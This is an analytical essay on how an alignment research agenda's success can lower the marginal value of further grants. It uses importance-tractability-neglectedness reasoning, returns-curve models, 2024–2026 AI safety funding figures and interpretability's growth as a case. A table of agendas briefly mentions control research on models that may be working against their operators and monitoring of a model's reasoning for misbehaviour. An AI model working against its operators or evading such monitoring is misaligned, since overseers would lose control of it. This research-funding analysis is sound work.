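# How a successful alignment agenda can lose marginal priority

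## How a funder compares alignment agendas at the margin

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. An alignment agenda is a line of this research with a shared method or question. Examples include interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is computing from its internal workings, and training a model on human ratings of its answers. Companies, universities, governments and philanthropic funders all pay for some of this work. Philanthropic funders have limited budgets, so they have to choose among agendas.

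When an alignment agenda succeeds, its total value can rise while the marginal value of funding it falls. The agenda may now be worth more to the world than anyone expected, but the next grant to it does less good than the same grant would have done a year before, because other funders have arrived and taken up the best projects.

### Total and marginal value

An agenda's total value is all the good its work does, while its marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or labour would do. A funder deciding on a grant controls only that next unit, so she ranks agendas by marginal value. An agenda's place in that ranking is its marginal priority.

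Donors easily confuse what a charity achieves on average with what their own gift would add at the margin. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* gives the invented example of a charity for puppies with rare diseases. A donor expects her gift to fund medical research, but the charity is rich and would have funded the research anyway, so her gift pays for one more professional puppy cuddler.

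The same gap can arise within an alignment agenda. In an invented example, agenda A spends $10 million a year, and each doubling of its spending adds 100 points of good, an arbitrary unit. Then a breakthrough makes the agenda clearly more promising than people believed. Each doubling now adds 200 points, and other funders raise its spending to $40 million a year. Agenda B has no breakthrough, and its spending and returns don't change.

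| | A before | A after | B throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $10 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Points added by each doubling | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| Total points, counted from a starting level of $1 million | 332 | 1,064 | 266 |
| Points added by the next $1 million | 13.8 | 7.1 | 11.0 |

Agenda A's total value has tripled, but the next million dollars spent on it buys about half of what it used to. A funder with a million to spare should have given it to A before the breakthrough but should now give it to B. A breakthrough doesn't always have this effect. If the newcomers had raised A's spending only to $15 million, the next million would have bought 18.6 points, more than it did before the breakthrough.

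Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has described its giving outside AI in these terms. In November 2026 it raised its commitments to the recommendations of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $4.5 billion over three years. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, acknowledged that more money lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants but still welcomed it. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* similarly says that an extra dollar to the funder's most mature grantees in effective giving and careers may return less than it did in the early days, but that the gains from further spending remain large. Both remarks come from a funder explaining why it wants to spend more, so they are weak evidence of how fast returns fall, though decent evidence of how funders think.

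### Three ratios and what cancels

The importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework is the best-known tool for comparing marginal value across different kinds of problems. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in 2014, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2016.

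80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* uses the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it; the opposite is crowdedness. Arepo (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, sets the three out as ratios, and their product is:

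$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Scale is the good done per percent of the problem solved, solvability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percent increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar (or per extra person, if the funder counts in labour), which is marginal value.

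Agenda A illustrates the equation. Suppose that a full solution to its problem were worth 10,000 points, so that each per cent is worth 100. Before the breakthrough, doubling spending solves 1 per cent of the problem, and an extra million is a 10 per cent increase on $10 million, so it yields 100 × 1/100 × 10, or 10 points. Afterwards, doubling spending solves 2 per cent, but an extra million is only a 2.5 per cent increase on $40 million, so it yields 100 × 2/100 × 2.5, or 5 points. (These figures are lower than those in the table because they spread the gain from a doubling evenly over its dollars, when the early dollars do more than the late ones.) The next grant loses value because the breakthrough only doubled solvability, while the newcomers' money quadrupled spending and so cut neglectedness to a quarter.

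Because the middle terms cancel, the equation is true of any problem, so it doesn't show that crowding lowers the value of the next dollar. That conclusion also requires diminishing returns, the premise that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours defends this premise by arguing that people take the best opportunities first. It thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so every doubling of spending buys the same amount of progress. It accepts that returns can increase at very small scales, and considers increasing returns more likely inside a single organisation than across a problem area. Arepo, among others, objects that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight.

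Neglectedness here means only how few resources a problem already has. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* uses the word for the good that one additional person would do, which is the whole product in the equation above rather than one of its factors.

Anyone applying the framework to alignment has to decide where one agenda ends and the next begins, and that decision can change the result. 80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones. Scale and neglectedness also have to be measured for the same problem. A funder who counts only the money going to one small technique, but credits it with the benefit of solving alignment as a whole, will overestimate how neglected the technique is relative to its benefit. 80,000 Hours also suggests considering where resources are heading, not only where they are today.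 If an agenda had its breakthrough last month, today's spending may be a poor measure of how neglected it is.

In practice, people use the equation more as a set of headings for judgement, and hardly anyone fills it in. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a placement description from the research training programme MATS, lists "I/N/T" write-ups of potential projects, with interviews of outside experts, among the possible tasks for fellows on that grantmaking team.

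### The equal-margins rule

A funder can use a ranking of agendas to decide where the next dollar should go, but not when to stop funding the top agenda. For that she needs the equal-margins rule, under which she moves money to agendas where the last dollar does more good until the last dollar does equal good in every agenda. Until then, she can do more good by moving another dollar.

With logarithmic returns the rule has a simple solution. Write *R* for an agenda's spending and *k* for the points that each doubling adds. Then

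$$V(R) = k\log_2 R, \qquad \frac{dV}{dR} = \frac{k}{R\ln 2}$$

and margins are equal when *k*/*R* is the same for every agenda, that is, when spending is proportional to *k*. After the breakthrough *k* is 200 for agenda A and 80 for agenda B, and the two share $50 million. Equal margins put about $35.7 million into A and $14.3 million into B. So $4.3 million should move from A to B, and then the moving should stop.

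Agenda A has lost its marginal priority but should still get five-sevenths of the money. Moving funds from A to B adds only about 8 points to a combined total of about 1,330, because the projects that lose funding under A are nearly as good as the ones that gain it under B.

The rule covers labour as well as money. In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu wrote that labour should shift between two kinds of safety work until one more unit of research in either area lowers the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. He treated this rule as obvious, and it more or less is, but people disagree about how much additional research in each area would lower that probability.

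Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the rule as how the funder has historically worked, within cause areas and sometimes across them. A funder can follow it without drawing every curve by setting a bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will make a grant, and holding different fields to the same bar. The more steeply a field's returns fall, the less its funding changes when the bar moves. Coefficient Giving compared its own bar with GiveWell's and judged that GiveWell's returns curve was flatter, which made its funding for GiveWell's recommendations more sensitive to a change in the bar than its other funding.

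The letter also announces a partial retreat from marginal thinking. Funding still falls well short of the opportunities, so trade-offs remain, but budgets were growing in nearly every fund, and many of the best past grants had been far above the bar. Those grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated an organisation, so ranking existing proposals would never have found them. The retreat seems smaller than it sounds, because the scarce resource in such cases is a grantmaker's time, and a funder can equalise marginal returns across hours just as it can across dollars.

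### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is close to the 2024 total.

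Other totals for the same funder cover different things. Its technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's letter. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest that a grantmaking platform compiles, arrives at $409 million for 2025 by adding up two of the funder's public grant lists. The November edition covers thirteen funders, and these are the ones that it expects to give $40 million or more in 2026:

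| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Compiler's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Hiring materials that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's own ceiling ("up to"), across all its focus areas |
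| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | A job posting from August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | The funder's published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | The funder's own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million (compiler's estimate) | $40 million | Private communication to the compiler |

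The five smaller funders add about $53 million, most of it estimated or extrapolated. The thirteen rows total roughly $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. These totals are rough because some money appears in more than one row and two funders have no figure for 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of the 2026 total. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and part of the Lightcone Commons money, so the table has fewer than thirteen independent sources of funding.

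The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain of the large figures. The foundation holds a stake in OpenAI worth around $130 billion, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports a plan to invest at least $1 billion in 2026. That sum also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes. The budget for the foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats and the safety of young users as well as model safety. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but Manifund notes that it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

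Much more money may follow. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and nobody has committed the money. Still, 1 per cent would be about $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to this work in 2025.

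In the scoring system that 80,000 Hours attaches to its framework, a tenfold increase in spending on a problem lowers its neglectedness score by two points. If spending across the field had grown as fast as Coefficient Giving's commitments did between 2024 and 2026, roughly sixfold, the field's score would have fallen by about one and a half points. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of three points or less between two problems as a close call, so this growth alone would not settle where the next grant should go.

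If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold rise in spending cuts the value of the next dollar to a sixth, unless the work has also become more tractable. Coefficient Giving believes it has, because more capable AI systems have made empirical safety research easier. The work would have to be about six times as tractable as it was in 2024 for the next dollar to do as much good as it did then.

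## What counts as success, and when it lowers the value of the next grant

An alignment agenda's success can raise or lower the value of the next grant to it, depending on the kind of success. A method may have worked in a demonstration, companies may have put it into products, researchers may have solved the problem they set out to solve, or the agenda may have gained prestige and people without solving the problem. Each of these changes the agenda's importance, tractability and neglectedness differently.

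| What happened | Importance that remains | Tractability | Neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Almost unchanged | Rises | Falls only if others respond |
| Adoption in products | Falls for the failures that the products now avoid | Rises where companies share tools and results | Falls, mostly for work that companies need |
| Solution | Falls towards zero | Little left to apply it to | Little left to neglect |
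| Prestige | Unchanged | Roughly unchanged | Falls |

A demonstration alone makes the next grant more valuable until funders act on it. Suppose one team hides a flaw in a small model and another finds it by examining only the model's internal workings. Funders would then know that the method can work, but no product would be safer as a result, so nearly all of the problem would remain.

The effect of adoption on the value of the next grant is harder to judge from total spending. When companies adopted training on human ratings, they began paying for work that a philanthropist might otherwise have funded, and they fixed some of the failures their customers would notice. Failures that customers don't notice can remain as important as before and nearly as neglected, even when the agenda as a whole looks well funded.

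Solving a problem lowers the marginal value of further grants because little is left to do, even if no other funders have crowded in. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model how a funder should spread her spending over the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI). They suggest treating the chance that outsiders solve the problem as a reason to discount the value of her own research. They concede that this is unrealistic because it assumes the solution comes as a surprise, when a funder would normally see it coming.

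Prestige is the purest case of crowding because it brings in students and grants without shrinking the problem or improving the methods. Newcomers who do the same work as the funder's grantees can therefore only lower the value of her next dollar, unless the prestige attracts much more capable researchers. From outside, this can look much like the aftermath of a real breakthrough, which also produces papers and new hires.

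### The argument in five premises

The case for giving a successful agenda lower priority needs five premises:

1. Success brings an inflow of money and people from others.
2. The inflow does work that the funder would otherwise have paid for.
3. The next unit of money or labour achieves less as total effort grows.
4. This loss is larger than the gain in productivity from the breakthrough.
5. Some other agenda now has higher marginal value.

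The first four premises together imply that the agenda's marginal value has fallen, but not that the funder should move her money. An agenda that was ten times as good as its nearest rival still comes first after losing half its marginal value. The fifth premise can also be true without the others, for instance because a rival agenda has had a breakthrough.

Premise 2 gives a reason to avoid crowded areas that is separate from diminishing returns. In an essay on neglectedness, Feng argues that money added to a well-funded area is more likely to duplicate work others would do anyway, while money in an obscure area may draw in other donors. But duplication partly depends on timing. Cotton-Barratt points out that if nobody does a piece of research now, somebody will probably do it later, so a grant's effect is the extra progress that exists at each later date. If a company would have run the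 same experiment two years from now, the grant produces the result two years earlier. That matters a lot if AGI may arrive within those two years, and much less if it is decades away.

Premise 3 depends on how the funder measures progress. Returns to chip research have fallen steeply if progress is measured in doublings of the number of transistors on a chip, but risen steeply if it is measured in transistors added. An OECD book on research productivity cites the finding of Bloom and colleagues that the research effort behind each doubling has grown nearly twentyfold. Yet each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year as in the early 1970s, according to a reply to *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

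Neither unit has an obvious counterpart in alignment, where the funder wants to lower the probability of catastrophe rather than increase the number of results. That probability can't fall below zero, so the reductions from further work must eventually shrink, even if papers and techniques come faster every year. They may not be shrinking yet, especially if the work lowers the probability only after progress passes some threshold.

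### How much new money a breakthrough can absorb

Premise 4 compares the productivity gain with the effect of crowding, and a small model shows that either can be larger. Let *R* be an agenda's yearly spending in millions of dollars, and let *a* be its productivity, which combines its remaining importance with its tractability. If returns are logarithmic, as in the earlier two-agenda example, the agenda's value is *a* ln *R* and its marginal value is *a*/*R*.

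Suppose a breakthrough triples *a* from 1 to 3 and yearly spending rises from $20 million to $100 million. Marginal value falls from 0.05 points per extra million (1/20) to 0.03 (3/100). The next million does 40 per cent less good even though the agenda is three times as productive. The numbers and the unit are illustrative.

Now suppose that value rises with the square root of spending instead:

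$$V = aR^{0.5}, \qquad \frac{dV}{dR} = \frac{a}{2\sqrt{R}}$$

With the same breakthrough and the same inflow, marginal value rises by about a third, from about 0.11 to 0.15. Returns still diminish, but too slowly to cancel out the productivity gain.

Both cases belong to one family. For value *aR*<sup>*b*</sup>, with *b* between 0 and 1, marginal value is *abR*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. If productivity rises by a factor *g* and spending by a factor *m*, marginal value changes by a factor of *g* × *m*<sup>*b*−1</sup>. Setting this equal to 1 gives the break-even multiple, the rise in spending that exactly cancels the breakthrough:

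$$m^* = g^{1/(1-b)}$$

For a threefold productivity gain, the break-even multiple is 9 when *b* is 0.5 (the square-root curve) and 3 in the logarithmic case, the limit as *b* approaches 0. An agenda that started at $20 million could grow to $180 million on the square-root curve, but only to $60 million on the logarithmic one, before its next dollar was worth less than it was before the breakthrough.

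The gain *g* must account for any importance that the success has removed. If a method has become three times as productive but has solved half the problem, *g* is only 1.5, and a 50 per cent rise in spending cancels that gain on the logarithmic curve.

Much therefore depends on the exponent *b*. Cotton-Barratt derives logarithmic returns from the way problems vary in difficulty. He assumes that difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each, and that harder problems aren't more valuable on average. Solving all the problems at one order of magnitude then costs ten times as much as solving all those at the order below, but yields about the same benefit. He excludes fields in which one discovery is much larger than the next biggest, and an agenda with a breakthrough may be such a field. For those cases he suggests a model of a single problem of unknown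 difficulty, which also tends to give logarithmic returns in expectation.

The law may fail at the beginning of a field, when returns can be higher. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields, and with its logarithm in mature ones. He doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If the pattern is real, returns should be higher for most alignment agendas, because they are young. But new funding also matures a field, so returns may fall towards the logarithmic pattern while the money is still arriving.

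*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, another Forum essay, derives the power-law curve from the distribution of grant opportunities. Suppose that the amount funders could spend at a cost-effectiveness of *x* or higher is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>, and that they take the best opportunities first. After they have spent a total of *R*, the next opportunity has a cost-effectiveness proportional to *R*<sup>−1/*α*</sup>. So 1 − *b* equals 1/*α*, and the break-even multiple is *g*<sup>*α*</sup>.

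A grantmaker can use this to guess the exponent by asking how much money the agenda could absorb if she halved her bar. If it could absorb twice as much, *α* is 1 and returns are logarithmic. If it could absorb four times as much, *α* is 2 and returns follow the square-root curve. In a comment on the essay, Cotton-Barratt still preferred his own assumption for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs, but thought that a power law might describe opportunities to fund research. He wrote that there could be a great deal of mediocre research on offer, particularly from people who know that a funder is paying.

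For AI safety research, Cook and Corlouer use an exponent of 0.3, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.1 to 0.6. These are Cook's personal guesses, and he says he spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's inputs. For global health, Coefficient Giving's *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* (2021) models GiveWell's recommendations with an exponent equivalent to 0.625, so doubling funding lowers marginal cost-effectiveness by 23 per cent. Coefficient Giving expected returns to research and advocacy to be closer to logarithmic, because this work depends more on people and less on goods that a charity can buy in bulk.

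| Returns | Exponent *b* | Rise in spending that cancels a threefold productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0 (limit) | 3 times |
| AI safety research, low end of Cook's interval | 0.1 | 3.4 times |
| AI safety research, Cook's central guess | 0.3 | 4.8 times |
| Square root | 0.5 | 9 times |
| AI safety research, high end of Cook's interval | 0.6 | 15.6 times |
| GiveWell's recommendations | 0.625 | 18.7 times |

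At Cook's central guess, the fivefold inflow in the example almost exactly offsets the breakthrough's effect on marginal value. Elsewhere in his interval, marginal value could be clearly lower or clearly higher. More data might narrow this range less than one would hope. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research effort, finds that the choices of data and method are both crucial, and that two existing methods are limited in applicability or accuracy.

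The productivity gain is, if anything, harder to estimate than the exponent. In Cook and Corlouer's model, existing research can make further research more productive by splitting a problem into parts that people can work on in parallel, or less productive by leaving a few bottlenecks that only a few people can tackle or giving newcomers more to learn. Their central guess is that these effects cancel, but their interval is wide enough that doubling the stock of research could either double the productivity of later spending or cut it to about a third. After a breakthrough that left such bottlenecks, *g* would be below 1, and the next dollar would lose value even without any inflow.

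It is also unclear what *R* should count. Cotton-Barratt's law concerns all the resources a field has absorbed so far, while Cook and Corlouer apply diminishing returns to each year's spending. The choice affects when marginal value falls. Suppose the agenda had spent $20 million a year for five years before its breakthrough, or $100 million in total, and that returns are logarithmic in that total. Marginal value triples on the day of the breakthrough. If spending then rises to $100 million a year, marginal value is still 50 per cent above its old level after one year, returns to that level after two, and drops below it in the third. If *R* counts yearly spending instead, marginal value drops below its old level as soon as the new money arrives.

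Both effects are probably real. Easy problems run out as spending accumulates, while a shortage of staff to vet proposals limits what money can do in any one year. Cook and Corlouer describe this shortage as a bottleneck for funders.

### The overlap share

So far the model has treated every new dollar as a substitute for the funder's own. Premise 2 is rarely true to that extent. If only a fraction *s* of the inflow does work that she would have paid for, the spending that matters to her next grant is

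$$R_{\text{effective}} = R_{\text{before}} + s \times \text{inflow}$$

where *s* is the overlap share. In the example the inflow is $80 million. If a quarter of it overlaps, effective spending is $40 million, and marginal value on the logarithmic curve is 3/40, or 0.075. That is 50 per cent higher than before the breakthrough, where full overlap made it 40 per cent lower. The table shows marginal value after the breakthrough as a multiple of its old level:

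| Overlap share | Effective spending | Logarithmic | *b* = 0.3 | *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $40 million | 1.50 | 1.85 | 2.12 |
| 50% | $60 million | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| 100% | $100 million | 0.60 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

On the logarithmic curve, the next dollar loses value only if more than half of the inflow overlaps, while on the square-root curve it does not lose value even if all of the inflow overlaps.

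A low overlap share is less reassuring than it looks, because the calculation assumes that the breakthrough also made the residual work (the part that the inflow leaves undone) three times as productive. The breakthrough may have helped only the part of the agenda that attracted the newcomers. If the residual work is no more productive than before, its marginal value with $40 million of effective spending is 1/40, or 0.025, half of what it was. The work would have to become twice as productive to keep the same marginal value. This risk is especially relevant after adoption in products, because the work that companies leave undone may be work that the successful method doesn't help with.

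Newcomers can also crowd out the funder by hiring the same people, even if they duplicate none of her projects. Feng cites AI safety as an example of a field that may lack qualified researchers rather than money. Suppose that product teams bid for those researchers until every project costs twice as much. The 0.075 in the example then falls to 0.0375, which is below the starting value even though three-quarters of the inflow went to different work.

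### Whether another agenda is now better

There is an argument that premise 5 should be false. Suppose that every other funder shares this funder's values and knowledge and follows the equal-margins rule. Then, by the reasoning in *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, they would fund the successful agenda only until its marginal value matched that of the alternatives. Crowding would remove the agenda's advantage but would never make it worse than its rivals at the margin.

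Real funders aren't like that, but if they are partly informed and partly like-minded, their spending is still evidence. In the essay's model, the funder can observe only part of *a*, and other people's spending may reflect the rest. Suppose she believes a breakthrough tripled an agenda's productivity, and sees careful funders with similar aims raise its spending fivefold. On the logarithmic curve, that increase would be about right if productivity had also risen fivefold, so she should at least consider that they know something she doesn't.

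The essay advises looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, such as a difference in values. By the same reasoning, the funder should worry most about crowding when the newcomers have different goals from its own. A company that pays for alignment work because it improves its product has no reason to stop when the work's marginal value for safety drops below that of another agenda.

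Too many researchers can choose the same problem even when they agree about what matters. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model researchers who choose among open problems of known value and find that too many go to the "hot" ones, those with the highest expected return per researcher. Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. To use invented numbers, suppose the problems are worth 100 and 60, and each researcher has a 50 per cent chance of solving whichever one she works on. If both work on the first problem independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent. They share an expected reward of 75, so each gets 37.5. Either would get only 30 by switching to the other problem, so both stay, although the expected total would rise to 80 if one switched. The second researcher on the hot problem adds only 25 to the expected total.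 The other 12.5 of her expected reward is what her colleague loses when she joins.

The model describes something like a patent race, with a fixed number of researchers. It probably also applies to academic researchers, since they compete to be first. It fits philanthropic funders less well, since they should be glad when somebody else solves the problem. The bias isn't universal either. Hopenhayn and Squintani mention later work by Lee in which the more valuable problem may attract too few people if it is also harder. They suggest subsidising the less profitable or less feasible lines of research, and note that private donors as well as governments can do this. That is close to the recommendation for an alignment funder in premise 5.

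Checking premise 5 directly requires a common unit for the good that different agendas do. In global health, Coefficient Giving converts health and income gains into the value of an extra dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year (Oehlsen 2024, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*). The essay treats the funder's work on catastrophic risks as separate from this system, so it offers no unit for comparing, say, interpretability with safety training.

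Even with a common unit, the estimates are rough. *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause* says that the funder isn't very confident that its bar, or the quick calculations it compares with the bar, are within a factor of two of the truth. The fall from 0.05 to 0.03 in the logarithmic example is only a factor of 1.7. If a funder with estimates this rough valued the agenda separately before and after its breakthrough, it could easily miss the change or get its direction wrong.

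She would do better to estimate the change directly, because errors that affect both valuations, such as a mistaken view of how much alignment matters, then cancel out. To do that, she needs the size of the inflow, the overlap share, the exponent, the importance that remains, and the productivity gain in the residual work. Of these, she may be able to look up only the size of the inflow.

To decide whether to move the money, she also needs the marginal value of the best alternative, but only as a fraction of the agenda's marginal value before its success. In the logarithmic example with full overlap, the successful agenda falls behind a rival only if, before the success, the rival's next million was worth more than 60 per cent as much as the agenda's.

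## Whether a breakthrough draws in money and researchers

Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of premise 1, that success draws in other funders and researchers. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, roughly as a programmer might work out what a program does from its compiled file. They have reported several breakthroughs since 2020, and the field has grown a great deal over the same period. It is harder to tell whether the breakthroughs caused the growth.

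### How much interpretability has grown

The podcast host Rob Wiblin said the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to July 2025. He was interviewing Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and who spoke of a couple of hundred people. These are impressions from people who know the field, and they don't show which years the newcomers arrived in.

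Companies took up interpretability early, partly because Chris Olah continued the work as he changed jobs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recounts that Olah started it at Google, continued it at OpenAI and then left with Amodei and others to found Anthropic, which made interpretability central to its research. By April 2025, when the essay was published, several of the major AI companies had interpretability teams, as did a few specialised startups and nonprofits.

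Universities were slower to take up mechanistic interpretability. Until mid-2023 most of the field's researchers shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI conferences, held a workshop on the subject. But Amodei was worried by reports that ICML had later turned down a popular workshop on it for reasons that looked like a pretext.

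Investors have put in the most visible money. The startup Goodfire announced a $7 million seed round in August 2024. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports the next round, in which Anthropic took part. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports a third, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million in about eighteen months, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2024. Much of the investors' money may pay for work that no alignment funder would have supported, since Goodfire sells a platform to businesses and has used its tools to study a model of DNA.

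How does this compare with other agendas? Arb Research, a research consultancy, published a "shallow review" of technical AI safety in 2025 that estimates how many full-time equivalents work on each one. These are some of its estimates:

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's outputs through further training | Over 500 |
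| Reverse engineering | Break a model into working parts and explain each one | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour | 10–100 |
| Control | Get useful work safely out of models that may be working against their operators | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
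| Heuristic explanations | Put explanations of a network's behaviour into formal mathematics | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Study the brain circuits behind human social and moral instincts | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 |

Reverse engineering and sparse coding, the core of mechanistic interpretability, together have between 150 and 300 people, which fits Nanda's figure. Under a broader definition that includes all fourteen of the review's entries for work on models' internals, the estimates add up to between 380 and 930. The estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73. Both sums count some people more than once, because the same names appear under several entries.

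The review's compilers acknowledge that its estimates are rough. They weren't specialists in most of the agendas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They describe the figure of over 500 for iterative alignment as true "in some sense". They also say they mostly catch work that is easy to write up as a paper, so they have probably missed more of the theory than of the interpretability work. The paper counts also suggest this. The review lists 202 papers on models' internals and 55 from the eight theoretical agendas, a ratio of less than four to one, while the midpoints of the staffing ranges give about fifteen to one. Either the theorists write far more papers per person, or there are more of them than the review found. Coefficient Giving funded the review and also funds many of the agendas it lists.

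By these rough figures, reverse engineering has between 10 and 200 times as many people as heuristic explanations, an agenda with a similar goal. If returns to labour are logarithmic, one more researcher would do equal good in either agenda only if doubling the labour in reverse engineering were worth 10 to 200 times as much as doubling it in heuristic explanations. Someone could believe in a factor of 10, because there may be few useful things to do yet in the smaller agenda, but a factor of 200 would need a lot of argument.

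### What caused the growth

The clearest case of researchers following a result concerns sparse autoencoders, a tool that finds combinations of neurons corresponding to recognisable concepts. Anthropic published promising results with them in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work and cite eleven examples from 2024 alone, including work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit EleutherAI. But several of these teams already worked on interpretability, so this is mostly evidence that a result can move researchers around within a field, whereas Premise 1 requires them to come in from outside.

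Amodei writes that several recent breakthroughs convinced him that interpretability was on the right track. He says that Anthropic was "doubling down" on it and investing in startups, and that it was an ideal time for others to join the field because the latest results had opened up many directions. Goodfire's funding round, in which Anthropic invested, came the same month. But the essay is also a recruitment notice, and Amodei gives a different reason for hurry in it, which is that AI is advancing so fast that interpretability may mature too late to matter. That concern alone might have led an executive to spend the same money.

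Coefficient Giving's growth is a useful check because the funder has given two main reasons for giving more and faster. One is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking bases this view on rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and his own daily use of AI. The other is that a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so the funder wants them to start growing now so that they can use that money well when it arrives. Neither reason is a breakthrough in alignment research, although the funder also believes, as noted earlier, that more capable models have made empirical safety research easier.

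Its biosecurity grants grew at nearly the same pace:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion (on track) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million (part of the year) |

The AI and biosecurity budgets both roughly doubled in 2025, and in 2026 the biosecurity budget had already reached five times its 2024 level, close to the sixfold growth in AI. Interpretability results can't explain the growth in biosecurity, so something common to both fields must explain most of the growth. Worries about AI also make biosecurity seem more urgent, which makes the comparison imperfect but supports timelines as the common cause.

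If funding for every agenda rises sixfold, each agenda's marginal value falls in the same proportion on the logarithmic curve, so a funder should still rank them in the same order. For an agenda to lose marginal priority after a breakthrough, it has to attract more than its proportional share of the new money. Success does seem to affect where the money goes. Coefficient Giving recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which it described as having pioneered agendas such as AI control. Timelines and expected wealth may explain why so much money was available, and Redwood's record of success helps to explain why some of it went there.

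Many researchers have their own reasons for choosing interpretability. It offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and much of it needs little computing power. Newcomers also learn skills that help them get ordinary machine-learning jobs. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda called the field "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning that certain people find its problems hard to resist, and thought it had better teaching materials than newer areas such as control. He expected it to attract more than its share of applicants for both reasons. He takes on about eight trainees every six months through MATS.

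Some people suspect that interpretability is popular for commercial reasons, because understanding a model could help a company improve it. Researchers in the field have answered that interpretability has contributed little to capabilities so far, and that its tractability is enough to explain its popularity. The theory about careers has the advantage that it could be true even if no company profits from the research, as long as students want jobs.

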